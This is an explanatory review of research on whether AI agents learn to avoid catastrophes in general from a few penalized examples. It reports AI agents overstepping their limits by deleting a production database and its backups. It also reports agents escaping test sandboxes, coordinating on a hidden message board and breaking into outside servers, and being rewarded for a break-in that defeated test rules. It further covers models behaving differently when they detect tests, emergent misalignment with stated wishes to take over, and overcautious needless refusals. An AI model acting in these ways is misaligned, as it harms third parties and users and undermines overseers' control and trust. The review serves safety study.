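# Whether AI agents learn to avoid catastrophes in general from a few penalized examples

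## What is being asked, and why severe examples are few

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and receives the result. The agents of 2026 are mostly large language models connected to tools, so an action may be a shell command, a database query or an email. Much of the older research used far smaller agents in grid worlds and video games. Both kinds have a *policy*, the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it.

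A language-model agent goes through several kinds of training. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including many passages about servers, passwords and people who got into trouble over them. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train it further to imitate given responses. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the agent acts, a grader scores the result with a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes behavior more likely if it scored high and less likely if it scored low. A *penalty* is a negative reward.

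Developers can discourage a severe action by showing the agent a safe alternative (a *demonstration*), marking the severe behaviour as the worse of two, or penalizing it. Scoring can also encourage a severe action. In its technical report on a security incident of July 2026, OpenAI describes an agent that had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a positive reward, so training reinforced the break-in.

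Reinforcement learning agents normally learn by trial and error. Developers cannot teach them to avoid a *catastrophe* this way, because a catastrophe is an outcome so severe or hard to reverse that even one occurrence is unacceptable. For example, a developer cannot let an agent repeatedly destroy a hospital's records until it learns not to. Small experiments use stand-ins, such as a simulated agent stepping into lava, but developers of real systems have only a handful of examples.

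The question is what an agent learns from that handful of penalized examples. Suppose developers train an agent on *n* examples drawn from *k* hazard families, where a family is a group of severe actions that do harm in the same way, such as destroying data or leaking credentials. They then test the agent on scenarios from families left out of training and record how often it takes a severe action. Because an agent that never acts would do perfectly on this test, they also record how often it needlessly refuses, stalls or asks for permission on *benign twins*, scenarios that look hazardous but in which the action is safe and authorized. An agent that has learned to avoid severe harm in general will have low rates on both. If it still takes severe actions in the new families, it has learned little beyond its examples. If it avoids them but also refuses the benign twins, it has become cautious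 about everything.

Developers face this question in practice. After releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic knew its safety training needed work but did not know which changes would "generalize beyond the specific scenarios we had caught".

### Three penalties and three rules

Take an agent that looks after a company's servers. Three times in training it runs into an obstacle (a full disk, a failed software update, a login that does not match), and three times it gets past the obstacle by issuing a command that deletes the production database, the live one that customers depend on. Each time it receives a large penalty. At least three rules fit this record perfectly:

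- the *command rule*: never issue that command;
- the *restoration rule*: never destroy, without authorization, what cannot be restored;
- the *freeze rule*: never change anything.

The rules come apart only on cases that the agent has not yet met.

| New case | Command rule | Restoration rule | Freeze rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrase:** the same obstacle in different words, and the same command would clear it | Refuses, rightly | Refuses, rightly | Refuses, rightly |
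| **Functional variant:** the agent could erase the disk that holds the database through the cloud provider's control interface | Erases it | Refuses, rightly | Refuses, rightly |
| **Different hazard family:** the agent could get a build to pass by posting live passwords to a public code repository | Posts them | Unclear: secrecy cannot be restored, but nothing is destroyed | Refuses, rightly |
| **Benign twin:** the owner asks in writing for the deletion of a spare copy with that command, and a tested backup exists | Refuses, needlessly | Deletes it, rightly | Refuses, needlessly |

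The paraphrase row does not distinguish the three rules, since all three predict the same thing. More training data of the same kind would not help, because even three hundred penalties for the same command would be consistent with all three rules. The command rule also allows some harmful actions and refuses some harmless ones. Observers could easily mistake its needless refusal on the benign twin for excessive caution, when the agent has actually learned to avoid a string of characters.

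Most people would want the restoration rule, but even that rule doesn't clearly cover the password leak, because read literally it applies only to destruction. A broader rule against any severe and irreversible harm without authorization would cover the leak, and it fits the three penalties just as well. Many worse rules also fit them, such as one against touching anything with "production" in its name. That word is a *surface feature*, which means it appears alongside the harm in training but does not cause it.

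Something close to the functional variant happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relates founder Jer Crane's account that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's written rule, which prohibited destructive commands in git (a system for tracking versions of code) unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule did not mention databases. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that deleting a database volume was far worse than anything on the list. So the model could state the broader rule in text after taking an action that its written rule did not literally prohibit.

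The case is suggestive at most, because it rests on the founder's account, the agent had been given an instruction rather than a penalty, and a model's later explanation is poor evidence of what produced the action. The loss was also not total. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that a three-month-old backup was still usable.

### Why the examples are few

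Severe actions are rare in the laboratories' own records. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of its Claude models for cases where a model had reached real outside systems. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. Those four incidents consist of seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million.

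That figure is low because the opportunity seldom arose, so it is weak evidence of how the models behave when it does. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises from one outside partner, in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, downloaded its user records and deleted an account. When Anthropic rebuilt the misconfigured exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the true rate is probably lower, but still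 far above one in 69 million.

The seven runs also count as fewer than seven independent examples, because four of them repeat one exercise in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. All seven involve breaking into outside systems during a hacking exercise, so *n* is seven but *k* is arguably one.

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 supplies many severe examples, but they vary much less than their number suggests, because the agents were stuck on impossible tasks and shared one set of tricks. Agents in an internal hacking evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, exchanged notes on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, where they executed code on 41 production servers. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November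 2026, alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack and that there were "at least 80 cyber incidents" overall. No court has tested these allegations. The agents read and copied one another's notes, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved.

Some agents read the board and declined to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the conduct was "clearly unethical. We won't." The question is therefore how often a policy takes a severe action, because a policy that avoids it in one run may take it in the next.

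Developers could get more examples by staging severe situations on purpose, but this is slow and difficult. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, against systems as large and messy as the real internet. It is hard to simulate such systems convincingly. In every simulated run in which a Claude model did severe harm, its written reasoning had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. A penalty for such a run could therefore teach the model another unwanted rule, to avoid the action only in tests.

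Developers also learn of severe actions late. Anthropic began its first review on 23 July 2026 and found incidents dating back to April. The review missed one from January, which was discovered in August. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about seven weeks before the company connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Nobody can label an episode as bad until someone finds it, and if it happened during training, it may have earned a reward.

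### What the laboratories say they trained on

The training that the companies describe is less direct than penalizing the incidents themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists new graders that reward an agent for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also lists new training environments in which agents should distrust unauthorized instructions and keep to their permissions even after they find exposed credentials. It does not say that transcripts of the incident are among the training data. Anthropic has made simulated versions of its incidents a standard part of testing before release. For training, it describes making an ordinary task impossible with a legitimate obstacle and rewarding the agent only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone.

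Both companies are thus training on the behaviour they think caused the incidents, recreated in other settings, and relying on that training to generalize. Neither is sure that it will generalize far enough. OpenAI writes that future incidents "may not resemble this one", and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns of different behaviours with different causes.

Some early evidence supports the approach. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it in two ways, one of which included more of these alignment environments. It then tested both versions on twelve held-out scenarios for biased reasoning, meaning that the model argues away evidence or rules that get in the way of its task. The median score, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), was 6 before the two training runs split. It fell to 2 with the extra environments and to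 4 in the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. The result is encouraging, though a model did the grading, the scores measure reasoning more than outcomes, and some of the scenarios are hacking exercises much like the incidents.

The history of those environments also shows why the rate of needless refusals matters. Anthropic had early versions of a few of them when it trained Mythos 5, and weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. It tried the model with and without them, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the environments. Anthropic released that version and now calls removing the environments a mistake.

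OpenAI's next model had problems in the same area. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not to give up easily at obstacles, and that some safety measures got worse again after improving in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published its list of remedies only a month earlier, which may have been too late for them to shape the model. The episode suggests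 that a developer cannot assume one model's restraint will carry over to the next, though it does not prove that such training fails.

Outsiders may soon know more about what goes into training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in the week of 16 November OpenAI named four organizations that will assess its models from inside the company, and that one of them, Apollo Research, will have access to training data.

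### Five views

All three rules fit the three penalties equally well, so something else must determine which rule the agent learns. Five views differ on what that is or whether developers should rely on it.

- Agents mostly memorize the examples that drew a penalty, and a new kind of hazard finds them unprepared.
- A pretrained model already has a concept of severe harm from its reading, so a few examples are enough to connect that concept to its conduct.
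- Reasons generalize better than demonstrations, and developers should teach the agent why an action is wrong.
- The agent should treat safe behaviour as evidence and infer the rule behind it, including limits that hold whatever the task.
- No set of examples can guarantee that a catastrophe will not happen, and a guarantee requires something more than examples.

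## The view that agents memorize the examples they were penalized for

According to this view, a policy learns whichever feature most easily separates the penalized episodes from the others, and the harm itself is seldom the easiest. The training algorithm receives the penalty as a number, without the reason for it, so nothing in the server agent's reward favors the restoration rule over the command rule. The network will then tend to learn the rule that is easier to find and represent. The command rule is easier because a command is a short string that looks the same each time, while whether data can be restored depends on backups, permissions and who relies on the data, most of which the agent would have to check.

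Both rules earn a perfect score in training, so researchers cannot tell from the score which one the agent has learned. Once the agent stops issuing the command, it also stops getting new evidence about the command's effects. It receives no more penalties, and because it never issues the command on a spare copy either, it never learns that the command would have been harmless there.

Most of the older evidence comes from small agents that researchers trained from random weights, without any text. These agents could learn about lava only as a patch of colored pixels that sometimes came just before a negative reward.

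### Lava on unseen maps

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested an easy version of the problem, in which an agent meets a danger in training and then the same danger in a new place. Each environment was a 5×5 grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping into the lava, and either event ended the episode. If neither happened within fifty steps, the episode ended with a reward of zero. In one setting the agent saw the whole map, and in a harder one it saw only the 3×3 cells around it and uncovered the rest by moving.

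The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A Q-network estimates the total reward that will follow each available action, and at test time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues trained the networks until they stopped improving on the training maps, then gave them one attempt at each unseen map. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and walking into lava as a catastrophe. The standard DQN still walked into lava on unseen maps after training on 1,000 maps. Agents that could see the whole map reached the goal more often than agents that couldn't, but their rate of catastrophes was about the same.

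Kenton and colleagues significantly reduced catastrophes by training nine networks separately, from different random starting weights, and having the agent act on the average of their estimates. In one illustrated position, one of the networks alone would have moved the agent left into the lava, but the average favored a safe move. The improvement bears on the memorization view because averaging would have changed little if all nine networks had learned the same shortcut. It suggests that many of the errors were particular to one network, which makes them look more like gaps in learning than a shared wrong rule.

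A blocker, which is a separate classifier trained on the states and actions recorded during training, also helped. It predicts whether an action will lead straight to catastrophe. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, the agent tries its next-best action, and if no action passes, the episode ends. With more than 100 training maps, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues think the blocker may have been too cautious, raising false alarms that ended episodes the agent could have solved.

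More maps would probably have helped as well. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents generalized perfectly after training on 10,000 similar grid worlds. That is somewhat reassuring for developers who can generate thousands of maps, but not for those who have only a handful of real incidents.

The second test used CoinRun, a video game in which a character must cross a level from left to right to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Ensembles did not significantly reduce catastrophes on unseen levels, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because of the delay between action and catastrophe. In the grid world, the fatal action comes one step before the lava. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several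 steps later, unable to change course in mid-air, so the network has to connect the penalty to an earlier decision that looked harmless at the time.

The reward may also have played a part. In CoinRun, the agent received −5 both for running out of time and for falling into lava, so training gave it no incentive to prefer the safe failure. The grid world had no penalty for running out of time.

The ensemble was still somewhat useful for warning of catastrophes. Each of its five networks estimated how well the episode would go. Kenton and colleagues used the mean and spread of those estimates to predict imminent catastrophes, so that the agent could call for human help. Including the spread improved predictions one step ahead when the agent had trained on 10 levels. It helped less with more training levels or when the warning had to come ten steps ahead. An agent that looks after servers would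 usually need the longer warning, because a damaging command may come well after the decision that made it likely.

### Running to the end of the level

The lava results don't show whether the agents learned a wrong rule or learned the right rule badly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separated the two. It also used CoinRun, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training and somewhere else at test time. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

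Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, and the agents had learned to go right. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agents that reached it kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases, so they had not learned to go to the wall where the coin usually is. In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the color more than the shape. An observer could not have predicted this preference from the training reward.

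More training alone did not fix this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, trained a standard agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

A small amount of variety in the coin's position did help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the CoinRun result, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues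 had to vary its position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location.

These experiments support the memorization view only by analogy, because they concern rewards, not penalties. They show that a capable agent can learn a wrong rule that fits every training episode. A few well-chosen counterexamples can help more than 100,000 ordinary examples, but choosing them requires knowing which wrong rule the agent might learn. The designers of the CoinRun test knew this because they had built the ambiguity into it.

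### Forgetting a danger that no longer occurs

An agent that has correctly learned to avoid a catastrophe may later forget. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, pointed out that a deep Q-network (DQN) trains on a buffer of recent experience. Once the agent reliably avoids a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the buffer. The training data then no longer discourages the fatal action, and as the network keeps changing, the agent can start taking that action again. They compared this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember to avoid them. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting, because catastrophes become a vanishing share of the data. Even on toy problems, their agents kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they went on learning.

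The remedy was to store the dangerous states separately and never discard them. A second network, the *fear model*, trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and predicts the probability *F* that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent's training then subtracts *λF* from the value of entering that state, where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. On the toy problems, agents trained this way learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and lost fewer lives.

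Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on what the fear costs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best possible policy enters the danger zone with probability at most *ε*. Then an agent trained with fear loses at most *λε* in average reward. The guarantee is only as good as the assumption that good policies stay away from danger. That is reasonable for a car and a cliff. It is less so for a server administrator, whose ordinary work includes deleting things, and for whom *ε* would be large. (Whether safety training in language models fades with further training is a separate question, since those models do not learn from a replay buffer of this kind.)

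### Caution as a reply

Some researchers accepted that agents would meet dangers in unfamiliar forms and tried to make them cautious there. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, let an agent practice first in varied simulated environments, where catastrophes cost nothing real. From this practice an ensemble of networks learned to predict what each action would do and whether it would end in catastrophe. In the new environment, the agent scored each possible plan *A* by

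*R*(*A*) − *λg*(*A*),

where *R* is the predicted reward and *g* adds up, over the steps of the plan, the share of networks that expect a catastrophe. An unfamiliar situation makes the networks disagree, so a plan can lose points even when most of them think it is safe. The agent also kept updating its predictions as it gained experience.

In a driving task, the agent practiced with cars between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide and then had to take a corner with a car 0.2 wide. Of the methods tested, only this one made the turn, by driving slowly and swinging wide. It did slightly worse than less cautious methods on cars and poles like those it had practiced with. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on balancing a pole much longer than any in training, nearly every episode still ended in catastrophe, although the cautious agent took longer to fail.

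A version that only avoided plans with low predicted reward did much worse on some tasks. On one, which used a simulated running robot with a disabled joint, it scored about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version trained on labeled catastrophes and nearly 1,200 for an agent with no special caution. The method therefore depends on practice that includes the relevant kind of catastrophe, and on someone labeling the catastrophes that occur. It works well for the grid-world failures, where the same danger appeared on a changed map, but is less useful for a new kind of hazard.

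*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) went further and had an agent avoid a danger it had never been penalized for. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, but she does not think of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. The paper's robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants, given the terrain she had in mind.

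The calculation runs as follows. Let *w* be a list of weights saying how good or bad each type of terrain really is, and let *φ* be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses on the training map when it follows the written reward. The robot's belief in *w* is then proportional to

*P*(*w*) · exp(*β w·φ*) / *Z*(*w*),

where *P*(*w*) is its belief beforehand, *β* reflects how good it takes the designer to be at writing rewards, and *Z*(*w*) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done on the same map. There is no lava on the training map, so the lava entry in *φ* is zero whatever the robot does. The lava weight drops out, and the robot knows as little about lava as it did at the start. It then samples several possible lists of weights and chooses the path that does best if the worst of them is true. Since some of the samples make lava terrible, it drives around.

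The robot avoided lava even in a harder test with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It performed worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted all terrain into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target before the robot could treat it as uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback, that the same robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Caution about everything new is a mild form of the freeze rule. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve a planning problem many times, so nobody could apply it directly to an agent with a command line.

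### Shortcuts in language-model agents

All of these agents learned what they knew from their training episodes. A language model starts with far more knowledge, so the memorization view needs separate evidence for language models. Reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, do learn surface features. They can come to favor long answers, as *DynaCF* (2026) notes. The closest test of the view on language-model agents is in *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

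Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which it is not. They attached a meaningless tag, styled like a label from a web index, to every factual question. Then they gave the trained model math problems with and without the tag. On a set of school-level problems, it searched the web in 0.9% of cases without the tag and 40.1% with it. Its accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without, 83.0% with) because it could ignore the search results and solve the problem anyway, so checking only the answers would not have revealed that the model had learned to search when it saw the tag.

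With another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, the shortcut appeared when at least 80% of the cued training examples went with searching, and mostly vanished at 70% or below. When Yang and colleagues attached cues associated with programming to the math problems, where the model had made little progress, the cues had almost no such effect. They also had very little effect on the factual questions, even though the model had learned to search well there. The study covers one model, with one short run for each condition, and an unnecessary search is much less serious than a deleted database.

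Yang and colleagues also penalized the agent 0.5 for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. Cue-driven searches fell to almost zero. However, they report results for the penalized model only on math problems, where never searching is the right policy. These results therefore don't show whether the model learned to search only when necessary or not to search at all.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also finds narrow learning, but without planting a cue. Lv and colleagues kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid its use. Agents trained by imitation often called it anyway, while agents trained by reinforcement learning paid more attention to the description, which counts against the view, at least for reinforcement learning. But both kinds of agent kept to the order of tool calls they had learned even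 after the instructions reversed it. Imitation-trained agents also learned almost nothing about stopping from added examples of recovering from lesser errors, which raised correct refusals on impossible tasks only from 0.2% to 1.7%. Adding examples of stopping after a fatal error raised them to 99.2%.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary skill instead of restraint and found a similar limit on generalization. Training a 3-billion-parameter model in a simulated web shop raised its score there by 72.56 points, but raised its average score in four other environments by only 6.29. Within the shop, a larger model trained only on easy tasks improved by 60.1 points on hard ones. If restraint generalizes as skill does, which nobody has established, the effects of penalties would carry over within a hazard family and much less between families.

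The 80% threshold offers little reassurance about catastrophes. A developer with thousands of examples can weaken a misleading correlation by adding cases that break it, but in Anthropic's seven runs, every shared feature, such as the setting of a hacking exercise, accompanies the harm 100% of the time. Yet the experiment behind the 80% threshold also counts against the simplest form of the memorization view, in which an agent can learn to rely on any feature that separates the examples. The tag worked because it looked related to searching, an association the model had learned before its reinforcement learning began.

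## The view that a pretrained model needs only a few examples

A more hopeful view also starts from what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Pretraining text already covers harm and careful administrators who avoid it, so three penalties only have to connect what the model learned from that text to what the server agent does.

A pretrained network already represents irreversible harm in some form, so a small change to its weights may be enough to make it avoid such harm generally. Learning to avoid one command while still doing the same damage by other means may take a larger change. The command rule would then lose its main advantage, ease of learning. Training on bad behavior provides some evidence that the general lesson is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues in which models learned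 to misbehave generally much more easily than to misbehave on one subject only.

### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out a detailed version of this view, the *persona selection* hypothesis, on Anthropic's alignment blog in February 2026. According to the summary in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee et al., 2026), a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters and points of view, including a generic assistant. Each character, with its typical conduct, is a *persona*. Later training often just brings out one persona and refines it. The model then acts as that persona would in situations the later training never covered.

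A simple calculation shows why three examples could be enough in principle. Treat the examples as evidence about which character the model should play. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(character | examples) ∝ *P*(character) · *P*(examples | character),

where *P*(character) is how readily the pretrained model would play that character, and *P*(examples | character) is the chance that the character would have held back in all three server cases. The numbers in this table are invented.

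| Character | Share before training | Chance of holding back each time | Share after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless administrator | 80% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Careful administrator | 15% | 100% | 75% |
| Timid administrator, who never changes anything | 4.9% | 100% | 24% |
| Administrator who avoids only that one command | 0.1% | 100% | 0.5% |

Three examples almost rule out the careless administrator, who would hold back three times in a row only once in a thousand attempts. But they don't distinguish between the other characters, who would all hold back every time. The careful administrator ends up more probable than the one who avoids a single command only because the model was much more likely to play the careful one before it saw the examples. The timid administrator keeps about a quarter of the total probability for the same reason, and more examples of holding back would not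 reduce that share. So the hypothesis gives a reason to expect broad avoidance, but it also allows for an agent that is cautious about everything.

Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, and nobody knows the real shares. The case for the view rests on experiments.

### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) worked with small open models trained to do little more than follow instructions. They read one such model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. To train it further, they rewrote 2,000 provocative questions from an Anthropic dataset as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of them refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 ordinary ones.

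As few as 100 safety examples made harmful responses less frequent, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, the model scored 77.16 without safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000.

Another of their tests supports the idea that the model already had the relevant concept. Even with no safety examples, the model gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. It had apparently learned to recognize the claim as objectionable but not to apply that knowledge when following instructions.

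But the same study also found narrow learning. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the rewritten instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often. A model that had taken on the character of someone who won't help burglars should have refused both the questions and the instructions.

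When the number of safety examples rose to 2,000, the model gave needlessly cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect their training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind. The model had learned to react to words that often accompany harm, which is closer to the command rule than to general timidity.

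### Insecure code and a change of character

A 2025 experiment made persona selection prominent. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It expressed willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained the model on secure code instead, so training on code was not enough to cause it.

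The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for showing interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The training sets were also large compared with the number of real incidents. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 code examples when they repeated the experiment on other models.

Persona selection offers a simple explanation of the result. Someone who hands over insecure code without mentioning the flaws is probably careless or malicious, so the examples bring out a character of that kind, along with its other opinions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the internals of such models and found that the strongest predictor of emergent misalignment was the activity of a feature associated with toxic characters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that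 Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment by retraining on a small amount of good data. On the persona reading, this retraining brought back the original assistant.

If narrow training can bring out a bad character, perhaps it can also bring out a good one. Del Pinal and colleagues tested this second possibility, which is more useful to developers who have penalized examples from one hazard family.

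### Training on harassment, testing on weapons

Del Pinal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to follow ordinary instructions without regard to safety. They tested this *helpful-only* model on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and it gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time. Since the model had received no safety training, any later drop in harmful answers had to come from pretraining or from the new examples.

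They then wrote four *constitutions*, each a list of ten principles for an assistant:

- The consequentialist constitution judges actions by their results.
- The deontological constitution forbids certain acts whatever the results.
- The virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics and asks for honesty, justice and good judgment.
- The subordinate constitution draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and asks for obedience to human authority.

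A much larger model used one constitution at a time to criticize and rewrite the helpful-only model's answers over three rounds. In one example, the helpful-only model had listed more than 35 ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The final rewrite was a refusal under every constitution, citing lost trust and cooperation under the consequentialist one and rights and dignity under the deontological one.

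Each trained model had a set of 1,000 examples, with 900 used for training and 100 kept for evaluation. Half of the 1,000 were ordinary helpful answers, and half were rewritten answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered all the usual categories for the broad models but only one category, either harassment or illegal activity, for the narrow models.

To keep the test fair, Del Pinal and colleagues had two language models check 700 candidate harassment requests for chemical or biological content, and removed the two requests that the models flagged. They checked 700 illegal-activity requests for misinformation in the same way and removed none. They then tested the models trained on harassment requests with chemical and biological requests, and the models trained on illegal-activity requests with misinformation requests. Each model answered every request five times, and the table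 gives the percentage of answers that Claude judged harmful.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological: trained on harassment only | Chemical and biological: broadly trained | Misinformation: trained on illegal activity only | Misinformation: broadly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 31.9 | 13.8 | 24.4 | 5.2 |
| Deontological | 36.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Virtuous | 44.3 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
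| Subordinate | 44.3 | 10.5 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

The helpful-only model had given harmful answers to 97.6% of the chemical and biological requests and 90.7% of the misinformation requests. Harmful answers then fell by more than half in every case. If the model had only memorized how to refuse harassment, the rates would have stayed close to where they started. The drop is good evidence against the simplest form of the memorization view, at least for chat models with 500 examples.

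The harassment-trained models still helped with roughly a third to nearly half of the chemical and biological requests, two to five times the rate of the broadly trained models. If a single failure is unacceptable, a developer could not rely on such a model to avoid catastrophes outside the categories it was trained on.

The choice of category also mattered a lot. Across all 240 requests, models trained on illegal activity gave harmful answers 9.5% to 19.4% of the time, compared with 18.5% to 35.8% for models trained on the same number of harassment examples. On chemical and biological requests, the models trained on illegal activity did about as well as the broad ones, giving harmful answers 4.8% to 14.3% of the time. Those requests weren't fully new to them, though, because Del Pinal and colleagues had screened the illegal-activity examples only for misinformation, and crimes can involve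 drugs or weapons. Some of the chemical and biological requests were also milder than the category's name suggests, such as one asking where to buy party drugs.

The judge counted every refusal as safe, and Del Pinal and colleagues did not test whether the model also refused harmless requests. Half of the training examples were ordinary helpful answers, which should have discouraged blanket refusal, but Bianchi and colleagues still found exaggerated caution after mixing in a much larger proportion of ordinary examples. The experiment therefore shows that restraint spread to new categories, but it may also have spread to harmless requests.

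### Did the models take on a character?

Broad refusal might come from a general tendency to be good, without any particular persona. To test this, Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would endorse each of 360 statements about ethics. The helpful-only model agreed with 63% of the deontological statements. After deontological training on harassment alone, it agreed with 96%, while the model given the equivalent consequentialist training agreed with 32%. The consequentialist model agreed with 84% of the utilitarian statements, and the deontological model agreed with 35%.

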